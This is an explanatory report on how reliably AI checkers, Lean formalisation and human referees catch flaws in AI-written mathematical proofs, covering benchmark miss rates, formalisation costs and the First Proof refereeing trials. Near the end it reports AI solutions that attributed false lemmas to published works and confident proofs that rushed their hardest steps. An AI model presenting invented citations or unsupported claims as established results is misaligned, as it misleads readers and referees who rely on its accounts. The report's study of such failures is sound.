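*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 checkers on proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 problems from recent olympiads and similar competitions. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier mistake.

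GPT-5 was the best checker, with a balanced F1 of 85.8 for individual steps and 89.5 for whole solutions. The share of flawed solutions it caught and the share of correct solutions it accepted averaged 89.7%. Together with the F1 of 89.5, this implies that one share was about 94% and the other about 86%, so GPT-5 missed at most about 14% of the flawed solutions. It was worse at identifying the first faulty step, scoring 69.7, or 75.7 when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it had marked as wrong. The weakest checkers accepted nearly every step.

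Models that were better at solving hard problems were generally also better at checking proofs, as the optimists would expect. But stronger models also made errors that were harder to catch. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught errors more easily in proofs by Claude, the weakest prover of the three, than in proofs by the other two. If provers improved and checkers did not, checkers would miss a larger share of errors.

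Newer models are good at grading olympiad proofs. Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models on three collections of proofs with human grades. On the largest collection, GPT-5.2 missed about 5% of flawed proofs. The smaller models were less consistent and modestly less accurate. The unweighted average of a and b across all prompts and collections ranged from 76.6% for the weakest model to 87.7% for the best.

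The results were much worse on VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests checkers. It contains 888 AI-written proofs that experts with doctoral-level training judged in detail. GPT-5.2 missed 35% of the flawed proofs, and GPT-5.5 missed 27%.

| Checker | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
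| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

The score in the last column also depends on the checker's explanation. Rejecting a flawed proof earns full credit if the explanation matches the experts' notes, three-quarters if the match is partial, and half if it is poor. The best score on this stricter measure was 65.1. GPT-5.5's correct rejections earned about three-quarters of full credit on average, so at least about half of the explanations were incomplete or partly wrong. A person following up such a report may look at the wrong step, find nothing wrong and accept the flawed proof.

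One proof from the collection, an example of what checkers have to catch, is meant to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. It argues that a shortest curve would have constant curvature and must therefore be a circle, then concludes that the circle is the shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number, since any number above 1 has a larger square and so can't be the largest. The theorem about circles is true, but the experts marked the last step of the proof as a fatal error.

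VerifierBench exaggerates how often checkers would miss flaws in an ordinary batch of proofs. Its designers had a model judge each proof several times and kept only the proofs on which the verdicts varied, which left out the easy cases. The benchmark also counts a proof as fully correct only if it has no errors at all, so some of the missed flaws may be just slips such as a wrong sign. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and later ones may do better.

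Special training already makes models better at checking proofs. Kong and colleagues trained a fairly small model to check proofs, using about 2,000 expert judgements and about 1,200 repaired proofs. Their checker runs eight times on each proof and accepts it only if every run does. On 94 proofs not used in training, it rejected 85.0% of the flawed proofs and accepted 79.4% of the correct ones, for a balanced F1 of 82.1. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs.

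This is also the checker that graded GPT-5.5's answers to the 245 problems, so its error rates give a rough idea of how many flawed proofs it let through. Let p be the true share of correct proofs among GPT-5.5's answers to the doctoral-level problems. The checker accepted 48.9% of those answers, so

0.794p + 0.150(1 − p) = 0.489,

which gives p ≈ 0.53. The flawed answers that it accepted then make up 0.150 × 0.47, or about 7% of all the answers and 14% of the accepted ones. On the undergraduate problems, the same calculation gives about 5% of accepted answers. Both are rough estimates, since they assume that the rates from 94 deliberately difficult proofs apply here. Even so, the combination of a leading prover and a specially trained checker appears to have let through about one flawed proof in every seven it accepted at doctoral level.

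### Whether checking is easier than proving

Checking a proof is easier than finding one because a checker has to follow only one argument, rather than choose among many possible ideas. Pandit and colleagues looked for evidence of this advantage by having three models check their own solutions. On most problems, a model labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly.

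A checker can match the author's score by calling every step correct without reading any of them. If 70% of the steps in a solution are correct, this checker will judge 70% of them correctly. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than accepting every step unread.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, but it scored 73.4 when judging whole solutions, so it could often recognise a flawed proof without being able to write a correct one. It was still a poor checker, missing about 41% of the flawed solutions by the same kind of calculation as for GPT-5.

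Kong and colleagues tested whether better provers make better checkers by comparing 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Skill at writing proofs correlated at 0.78 with skill at rejecting flawed ones. But it correlated at −0.49 with accepting correct proofs, so the better provers also tended to be stricter, and its correlation with overall balanced F1 was only 0.21. The first figure supports the optimistic view, since the forecast is mainly about missed flaws.

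A model that rarely makes a certain kind of mistake can still miss it in a proof it didn't write. When GPT-5.5 failed to prove a theorem, it most often misread the problem or set out to prove the wrong thing. Only 2 of its 94 failures were mainly due to an incomplete argument or a similar structural fault. But when it checked proofs, it accepted 25 with faults of this kind and 74 with errors of reasoning.

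Naik and colleagues found that models checking proofs sometimes repeat a flawed argument and approve it, and sometimes supply a missing argument themselves without reporting the gap. A more capable model could be more prone to the second mistake, because it can fill more gaps. One of the prompts in their study makes use of this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and reject it if it needs any real repairs.

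### Repeated checks and shared blind spots

Running a checker again costs little compared with hiring another referee. If each run misses 30% of flawed proofs and the misses are independent, a rule that accepts a proof only when all five runs accept it would let through about 0.24% of flawed proofs (0.3⁵). But if all five runs miss the same flawed proofs, the miss rate stays at 30%.

Real checkers should fall in between. Suppose that a checker never catches 10% of flawed proofs, and that each run independently misses 22% of the rest. One run then misses about 30% of flawed proofs. Five runs miss about 10%, and more runs barely reduce that. The flaws that survive are almost all ones the checker cannot detect, and these are also the most likely to survive if developers train provers against the same checker.

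Requiring all eight runs of the trained checker in AdvancedMathBench to accept a proof cut its miss rate from 23% to 15%. If the runs had been independent, the miss rate would have fallen below one in 100,000. The share of correct proofs accepted would also have fallen, from 81.4% to about 19%, but it fell only to 79.4%. The runs mostly agreed with one another, whether they were right or wrong.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over as many as 16 quick runs of a small model and found no meaningful improvement over a single run. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9. Naik and colleagues ran their best prompt 12 times and found the verdicts highly correlated.

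The natural reply is to use checks that differ from one another. Naik and colleagues used an AI system to write 12 prompts that each look for a different kind of problem, such as false lemmas, unsupported claims or conclusions that do not follow. The strictest prompt alone found 108 of the 140 errors in their test set, and the 12 prompts between them found all but three. But the system had refined the prompts on the same proofs, and some of the prompts also rejected many correct proofs.

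The researchers therefore designed a second set of 12 checks, in which a general prompt runs five times and seven specialised prompts run once each. A proof passes if at least eight checks accept it. This raised the average of a and b for the smaller models by up to 9.1% and brought some of them level with the leading models. The new set also did better than repeating one prompt 12 times, so some of the blind spots come from the instructions rather than from fixed limits of the model.

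Using several models is another way to vary the checks. MathArena graded its 2026 olympiad proofs with a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When their scores were close, the jury took the lowest. Otherwise, each model saw all three evaluations and graded again, and the jury took the lowest new score. Gemini on its own gave Claude's proofs 66.1%, and Claude gave them 58.9%. The jury gave them 46.4%, close to the 47.0% they received after human review.

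However, GPT-5.4 alone also gave them 47.0%. Because the jury takes the lowest score, its accuracy may come more from one strict member than from using three different models. A jury also cannot catch a flaw that all its members miss, and models from different companies may miss the same flaws if they were trained on much the same mathematics.

### Errors that the experts missed

All these miss rates depend on the human labels being right. If an expert overlooks a flaw and labels the proof correct, a checker that finds the flaw loses marks for rejecting the proof. AdvancedMathBench makes this assumption explicit in its instructions for scoring a checker's explanation, which call the experts' judgement an "oracle" and forbid any independent grading of the proof.

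Suppose a benchmark contains 600 correct proofs and 400 flawed ones, and the experts who label them miss the flaws in 20. A perfect checker would reject all 400 flawed proofs, but 20 of those would be among the 620 labelled correct, so its balanced F1 would be 98.4. A checker that missed exactly those 20 would score 100. The worse checker would score slightly higher, entirely because of flaws the experts missed, which are the kind the forecast is about.

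The experts who labeled the proofs may also have missed the same errors as the checkers. In AdvancedMathBench, the experts could see assessments by AI models, though they were told not to trust them by default. At MathArena, the human reviewers could read the jury's explanations. For the two geometry problems, which many models had solved with pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the jury had already found every relevant issue and focused on grading those issues consistently. Close agreement between the jury and the human grades on these problems is therefore weak evidence that the jury missed nothing.

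Disagreements between checkers and labels can help correct the labels. If a checker rejects a proof that experts accepted, the experts can re-examine the step it flagged, and confirming a specific flaw is usually much easier than finding one. Kong and colleagues classified GPT-5.5's rejections of 95 proofs labelled correct, and attributed 94 to excessive strictness. That suggests the experts had missed few flaws, but the researchers' list of explanations had no category for a wrong label except "other".

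A better test of whether AI checkers can outdo experts is to use them on work that a specialist has already read. The best example is Masullo's manuscript, in which mathematicians using AI models quickly reported errors that Conrad, a specialist, had missed in months of reading. A person wrote the manuscript, and no journal had accepted it, so the case does not show how AI checkers would perform on refereed papers or on AI-written proofs.

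Those people also had to tell real errors from false alarms, which becomes harder as errors become rarer. Suppose that only 50 out of 1,000 proofs are flawed, and that a checker has the same rates as GPT-5.5 on VerifierBench. It would reject about 37 of the flawed proofs, but also about 200 of the 950 correct ones. Someone who followed up every rejection would find more than five false alarms for each real flaw. Checkers should raise fewer false alarms on ordinary proofs than on ones chosen for their difficulty, but until that rate falls a long way, finding the errors will require someone to investigate many false alarms.

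## The view that formal checking keeps evaluation tractable

In *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Bailey (2026) states the Kepler conjecture in one sentence: no arrangement of equal spheres is denser, on average, than the usual stack of oranges in a supermarket. After the referees failed to certify all of his proof, Hales started a project to write a formal one. He and his collaborators completed it in 2014 with HOL Light and Isabelle, two proof assistants older than Lean.

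The formal proof is even harder to read than the original, but nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true. A program has checked every step, so a person needs to read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

Optimists about formal checking expect the same to happen with AI-written proofs. A program applies the same rules to every page, and fluent prose does not affect whether it detects a missing case. Whether the optimists are right depends mostly on how much work it takes to translate mathematics into a formal language.

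### How Lean checks a proof

In programming, a type is a kind of data, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Before running a program, a computer can check that each value has the type the program expects. Lean applies the same idea to mathematics. In *ProofBridge*, Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) explain that in Lean every statement is a type, and proving the statement means constructing something of that type, called a term. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

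Terms are tedious to write by hand, so people write tactics instead. A tactic is a command that either proves a goal (a statement that still needs a proof) or replaces it with simpler goals, while Lean assembles the term in the background. When no goals remain, the kernel checks the finished term and accepts the proof if the term has the type given by the statement.

Here is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, with a proof in Lean:

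```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  refine ⟨a + b, ?_⟩
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `by` is the statement. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards. So the statement is that for any two such numbers m and n, if m is twice some number a and n is twice some number b, then m + n is twice some number c.

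The four lines after `by` are tactics. The two `obtain` lines take a and b from the assumptions, along with the equations m = 2a and n = 2b. The `refine` line supplies a + b as the number c, which leaves the goal m + n = 2(a + b). The last line replaces m with 2a and n with 2b, then multiplies out the right-hand side using the library theorem `Nat.mul_add`. Both sides are now 2a + 2b, so no goals remain. The tactics have built a term that contains the number a + b and a proof that m + n is twice that number.

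The informal proof of this theorem did not explain why a + b is a whole number. In Lean, a and b have type `Nat`, and adding two terms of that type gives another, so the kernel checks this step too.

A flawed proof cannot be completed in Lean. For example, the student who called both numbers 2a would propose 2a as c. After the same replacements, the goal is 2a + 2b = 2(2a), which no tactic can prove because b may differ from a. Lean reports an error and displays the unproved equation.

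### What a reader still has to trust

The kernel checks the term the same way no matter who wrote the tactics, so a reader doesn't have to trust the author. This also answers the worry that one computer is checking another's work. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that AI models are statistical and fuzzy, while Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules literally.

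Readers still have to trust some things. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who writes the blog Xena, warned in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that AI-generated Lean code needs to pass four tests before anyone relies on it. The formal statement must be correct, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement and no other, and the finished proof must be valid. Eight days later, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it passed all four.

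The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is two lines long. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it from Mathlib. The statement is that every complex number s at which the Riemann zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is a negative even number or 1. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition before the proof existed.

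The 17 million lines could still prove a different theorem under the same name. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the intended statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. A proof can also depend on an unproved assumption, because Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof or declare a new axiom. Sutherland therefore listed every axiom that the main theorems use and found only Lean's three standard ones.

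The kernel might contain a soundness bug, so the volunteers ran several kernels written in different programming languages. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, but it assumes that Mathlib's definition is the intended one.

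These checks were quick. Con-leche checked the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another kernel, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80. Alpöge said his work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A referee reading 50 pages a day would need more than 13 years to read them. Sutherland ran the checks with an AI coding tool made by Anthropic, which employs Alpöge, but dozens of people compiled the library themselves and got the same exported proof.

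### Translating mathematics into Lean

Lean can only check mathematics written in Lean, and translating a proof into it used to take experts a long time. The formal version has to include steps that a paper may leave out as obvious, along with any earlier results that Mathlib lacks.

Formalising proofs is worthwhile partly because it exposes errors. Jana and colleagues mention that Terence Tao found a significant bug in his own 2023 paper on an inequality while formalising it. Tao is among the best mathematicians alive and knew the proof as well as anyone could.

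Some AI systems translate only the statement of a theorem into formal language, while others start from a formal statement and look for a proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof took the second approach and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems by hand. Translating a whole informal proof is harder because the system must produce both a formal proof and a formal statement that means the same as the original.

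Lean cannot test whether a translated theorem means the same as the original. Jana and colleagues test this by looking for Lean proofs that the translation and a trusted formal version of the theorem imply each other. Their system improved on its base model by 31.14% on this measure, but by only 1.64% on the share of translations that Lean accepted. Getting Lean to accept a translation was evidently not the main difficulty. Their test requires a trusted formal version, which new theorems rarely have.

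*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models of late 2025 could write formal proofs. Its 200 problems come from textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams. Experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements for the models to prove, and other people reviewed them. Each model had 40 turns in which it could search Mathlib, run code and read Lean's error messages.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.5%. An average attempt by Claude cost $1.34 and took 67 minutes, so each successful proof cost about $4. The problems were easier to formalise than much of current research, because Ravi and colleagues chose only problems that Mathlib's existing definitions could express.

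A failed attempt to formalise a proof is weak evidence of an error if the system also fails on many correct proofs. Suppose one proof in ten is flawed and no flawed proof gets through formalisation. If a system can formalise only a third of correct proofs, a failed attempt raises the chance that a proof is flawed from 10% to 14%. If the system can formalise 95% of correct proofs, a failed attempt raises it to 69%. A strong formaliser would therefore help to locate flawed proofs as well as certify correct ones.

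In practice, some flawed proofs would pass the check, because a system may repair the argument or prove the same theorem another way. The theorem would then be correct, but the informal proof would still contain the flaw.

### From single theorems to whole papers

Formalisation systems improved quickly during 2026. To formalise a whole paper, they usually divide it into definitions and lemmas, work out which depend on which, and assign the pieces to many copies of a model. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that holds fixed the formal statements that the pieces share, so that the copies can work in parallel without contradicting one another. Its developers tried it on 20 papers in mathematical optimisation.

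Better models seem to need less of this organisation. In *LeanFlow*, Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues (2026) formalised two papers, one in number theory and one in measure theory. With the open model Kimi-K2.6, their full system finished both within a budget of 2,000 model calls, but versions without its task queue ran out of calls. With GPT-5.5, every version finished. Two papers are a small sample, but the result suggests that some of the difficulty disappears as models improve.

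Individual researchers can now do this too. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, one researcher had used AI to formalise 20 papers in economics and computation fully and another four partially. The code came to 986,391 lines, or about 41,000 per paper. Taylor (2026), a mathematician, writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers, and he gives instructions.

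Fermat's last theorem is the largest test of formalising an existing proof. Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million, partly to formalise a modern proof of it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised an older version of the proof in 11 days. The result contains about 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Human input was limited to occasional advice on what to do next, such as which theorem to finish soon.

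Early attempts failed because the copies of Claude lost track of the project's state and stopped working together well. The copies succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that records all the theorem statements and how they depend on one another. Each copy could consult this record to decide what to prove next and look for results others had already proved.

Buzzard compiled the code and confirmed that it proves the right statement. In *FLT* (2026), he writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the result, since he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was sound. He was excited because it shows what AI can formalise. He expects that if a group of AI agents can work through thousands of pages in 11 days, they will soon formalise new research as it appears. They could also find places where published papers rely on results "known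 to the experts" but nobody has written those results down.

The proof of Fermat's last theorem was in some ways an easy case for formalization, despite its size. Experts had spent three decades explaining and simplifying it, and Claude followed one of their expositions. A new AI-written proof would have no such literature, and the translator would not know in advance that the argument works.

### Buzzard's two worries

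Buzzard has worried both that informal AI proofs may be wrong and that formal libraries may be too small to check them. *Where is mathematics going?* explains the first worry by comparison with arithmetic. A language model working alone can multiply one-digit numbers but not ten-digit ones, and developers solved this by teaching models to write a short program. Similarly, a model working alone can prove Pythagoras's theorem but makes errors or leaves gaps when attempting a modern conjecture. Buzzard asks whether writing in Lean could remove those errors, as writing programs did for arithmetic.

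The comparison is good up to a point. A multiplication has only one reasonable translation into a program, while a research theorem may depend on many definitions, any of which the model could get wrong.

The worry about libraries is that Lean lacked many of those definitions. In *Accelerating mathematics*, online by February 2026, Buzzard noted that Mathlib was missing "literally hundreds" of the definitions that modern mathematics uses. Until someone defines an object in Lean, nobody can state a theorem about it there or check a proof. AI systems had already used Lean to solve some problems posed by Paul Erdős, but those problems are easy to state.

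Filling such gaps used to be slow. In 2020, Hartnett reported in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that Mathlib covered most of the first two years of an undergraduate degree, but Lean still lacked undergraduate complex analysis. Buzzard and two colleagues had defined perfectoid spaces in Lean, about a decade after Peter Scholze introduced them, and the definition required more than 3,000 other definitions. Hartnett thought Mathlib would probably need decades to reach the level of a research library.

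Much of this worry is now out of date. Mathlib now contains enough complex analysis to state the Riemann hypothesis. In *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time*, Buzzard reports that his team of postdoctoral researchers has written Lean statements of 50 important recent theorems from *Annals of Mathematics*. The formal proof of Fermat's last theorem required Claude to build large parts of modern number theory along the way.

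The company AxiomMath says its AI agents have formalised the Stacks Project, an open reference work that covers much of algebraic geometry. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, the agents turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean. A member of the company's technical team says this fills a major gap for researchers who want to verify new work in the field. If independent users find the definitions sound, the formalisation will probably help more with checking ordinary research papers than a formal proof of any single famous theorem would.

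But these additions are not yet part of Mathlib. Boldt (2026) notes in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that people still do almost all the work of turning raw AI output into code that meets Mathlib's standards. The formal proof of Fermat's last theorem is more than five times the size of Mathlib, so that work could take a long time. Until it is done, a theorem may rest on definitions that few people have read. The Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because experts had already vetted its definition, but a theorem about a newly invented object will not have that advantage.

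Models can now write most missing definitions when they need them, but someone still has to confirm that they are the right ones, and the main shortage is now of people to do that review.

### Whether formalisation can keep up

Formal checking can keep evaluation practical only if the cost of formalising a page falls at least as fast as the total number of pages grows. Suppose mathematicians and AI systems produce N proofs a year, averaging L pages each, and formalising a page costs c. Formalising everything then costs N × L × c a year. If the number of proofs triples and their average length doubles, c has to fall to a sixth of its old value to keep the total cost the same.

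Formalising only some of the proofs would help less than it might seem. Without formal checking, the number of accepted flaws is N × e × m, the number of proofs times the error rate times the miss rate. If a share f of the proofs also have sound formal versions, and the rest are no better or worse than before, the number of accepted flaws becomes

N × (1 − f) × e × m.

If N grows tenfold and the two rates stay the same, f has to rise from zero to 90% to keep the number of accepted flaws constant. Formalising half of the proofs would still leave five times as many accepted flaws as before. OpenAI has the resources to formalise more than almost anyone, but it supplied Lean code with fewer than half of its 722 manuscripts.

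Developers have published only a few figures for the cost of formalisation. One comes from *Beyond the Library* (2026), which describes a project that used more than 20,000 AI agents to formalise a textbook on algebraic combinatorics. Another comes from a small experiment at Anthropic on Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

| Task | Size | Time | Published cost |
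|---|---|---|---|
| FormalProofBench, average attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 | One theorem, formal statement supplied | 67 minutes | $1.34 |
| Combinatorics textbook | 500 pages, about 340 main theorems | – | $100,000 |
| Fermat's last theorem | 13 million lines of Lean | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens |
| Vinogradov's theorem | One major theorem | 3 days | Three personal Claude subscriptions |

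Formalising the textbook cost about $200 a page. At that rate, formalising all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts would cost about $2.9 million if they averaged 20 pages each. That is a small sum for a leading AI company but far beyond the budget of most mathematics departments. Research papers could cost more per page than a textbook because they rely on more outside results.

Anthropic did not give a price for Fermat's last theorem. At $50 per million output tokens, for example, six billion tokens would cost $300,000, not counting the text the model had to read. That would be less than Buzzard's grant, but his grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

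Formal proofs of new results also seem to appear sooner. Boldt describes two cases from 2026. In May, an AI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and a Lean version followed a month later. In July, OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks, along with a Lean version.

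This evidence suggests that formalisation is getting cheaper, but it does not show how fast. The tasks in the table differ in difficulty, and the table does not give the cost of the same work at two different dates. The amount of material to formalise is also growing, so a fair test would formalise similar papers every few months and compare the change in cost with the growth in the number and length of new proofs.

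One reason to expect formalisation to keep taking less work is that formal work accumulates. According to Asterisk magazine's account of Lean, mathematicians have less to build from scratch as the library grows. A paper on algebraic geometry should take less work to formalise if its authors can use a formal version of the Stacks Project.

Models have also started to write Lean while they look for a proof. Anthropic reports that Claude formalised many of its recent results while proving them, and that it seems to use partial formal proofs to test its ideas. If that becomes normal, a system that finds a proof will already have done most of the checking, and formalisation will no longer be a separate task that has to keep up with the supply of proofs. This is probably the best argument for the optimistic view, though it rests mainly on one company's description of its own work.

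Journals could also make authors responsible for formalisation. Boldt argues that anyone who reports a result obtained with a language model should have to supply a formal proof. He says it is fair to ask more of these authors because they do much less work than other mathematicians, and that the rule would protect referees from having to check large numbers of quickly generated papers. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which many mathematicians have endorsed, calls for formal proofs only where they are feasible and appropriate. Under a strict rule, the amount of formalisation would grow with the number of papers, but the rule would only work if authors disclosed their use of AI.

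People would still have to read the formal statements, so formal checking removes only part of the work. The amount of reading grows with the number of theorems but hardly at all with the length of their proofs. For the papers in *EconCSLib*, the AI agents and Lean have finished their part, and an AI judge has concluded that the formal statements match the papers. *EconCSLib* calls the remaining human check "expensive", and it had not been completed by July 2026.

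## Whether specialists still find the flaws

Specialists have examined AI-written proofs of research results in three rounds of First Proof, and other mathematicians began reading OpenAI's 722 manuscripts when the company published them. They have found many flaws, most of them within days. They may also have missed some, since errors in human mathematics have sometimes taken decades to find.

### The February trial

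In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered each in at most five pages and kept the answers off the internet. For about a week in February 2026, anyone could try the questions with any AI system. Mathematicians discussed the results on a public message board, but the organisers did not grade them.

The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that two publicly available models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. Moskowitz writes in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the AI entrants together solved at least six of the ten. He adds that the organisers found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

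One of OpenAI's proofs came closest to being believed at first and refuted later. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, six of its solutions had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians then found possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI also listed five likely successes, leaving out problem 2, but The Sociable does not say whether the solution to problem 2 was the one in doubt. A favourable opinion formed in a few days is much less than acceptance after careful reading, so this case is weak evidence that specialists miss flaws.

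### Thirty referees in June

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. Castelvecchi (2026) writes in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems that were not in the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

The referees met at Harvard for two days. They saw the solutions under animal names, so they did not know which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors turned their reports into one of four verdicts. Revisions counted as major rather than minor if somebody would need to review the repair, which is the same test this report uses to define a flaw. The organisers told the referees not to rate a correct, comprehensible solution below minor revisions, however bad its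 writing or citations.

The table counts the verdicts in Abouzaid and colleagues' report on the second batch. It covers 39 solutions because a technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem. The Princeton team said faults had also corrupted parts of its run.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
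| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems, and 22 failed. Models probably fail less often in ordinary use, because the organisers had tested several leading models on the problems beforehand and none had solved any.

Ten of the 22 failures were easy to recognise. Five solutions included a statement that they were incomplete, three gave a wrong answer to a problem whose author already had the right one, and two did not address the question. In the other 12, a referee had to find the fault in an argument.

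### Agreement among the referees

The editors' summaries record no case in which referees of the same solution disagreed about whether its mathematics was correct. They disagreed about how serious a fault was, or about the writing. One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to the first problem essentially flawless and another asked for minor revisions, but both thought the proof was right. On the problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, the referees agreed that ProofCouncil's proof had a major gap and debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. On the last problem, one of ChatGPT's three referees placed its solution between rejection and major revisions, while the other two favored major revisions.

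This agreement is somewhat reassuring. If specialists often overlooked serious flaws, and different specialists overlooked different ones, some referees would have accepted proofs that their colleagues rejected. But referees would also agree if they all overlooked the same flaw. These referees could ask each other clarifying mathematical questions, so their judgements were not fully independent. The editors wrote the summaries after reading all the reports and may have left out small differences.

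The referees compared the AI solutions with the author's own proof, which journal referees usually cannot do, so they knew one correct route to the result and where the difficulty lay. That knowledge helps less when a model takes a different route. On a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation, for example, ProofCouncil found a new argument and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the authors had. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

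Undetected flaws are probably most likely in accepted proofs that are hard to read. One referee thought the UCLA system's solution to a problem about lattices was technically "essentially flawless", but warned that its arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". The other two referees also found it correct. The organisers have published all the solutions and referee reports, so anyone who finds a flaw in one of the 17 passing proofs can show that the referees missed it.

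### A false lemma about weighted sums

The third problem in the June batch starts with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Each weight has its own coin, which lands heads with probability p, and the weights whose coins land heads are added up. The average total is p. The task is to find the values of p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

Some values of p are easy to rule out. With three equal weights and p between 1/3 and 1/2, the total reaches p only if at least two coins land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 0.4, that probability is 0.352, which is less than p. Two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because both coins must land heads, which has probability p², and p² is less than p.

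The hard part is proving the inequality for p up to 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. That conjecture concerns how many subsets of a list of numbers have a non-negative sum, and it has been open for almost 40 years. Milojević and Sudakov suspect that proving the inequality up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the conjecture.

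The UCLA system's solution, submission 3B, correctly ruled out the bad values. For the rest, it relied on a comparison theorem and an estimate for sums with equal weights, and presented both as consequences of published work. Neither result seems to appear in the works it cited. The referees also disproved the comparison theorem with an explicit counterexample. All three recommended rejection.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a similar attempt. Its comparison lemma reduced sums with unequal weights to averages of sums with equal weights, and again the lemma was not in the cited sources. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open.

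A specialist who knew about these conjectures had reason to distrust both proofs from the start, because they used a few lemmas supposedly taken from the literature to settle a question that should have been very hard. A non-specialist would not have had that warning, and would have had to look up the citations or find a counterexample.

### Where the flaws were

The June referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed through the hardest ones. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that they noticed this unusual "texture". One passing solution explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to the matroid problem covered easy material at length, then gave only one vague paragraph for the most important step.

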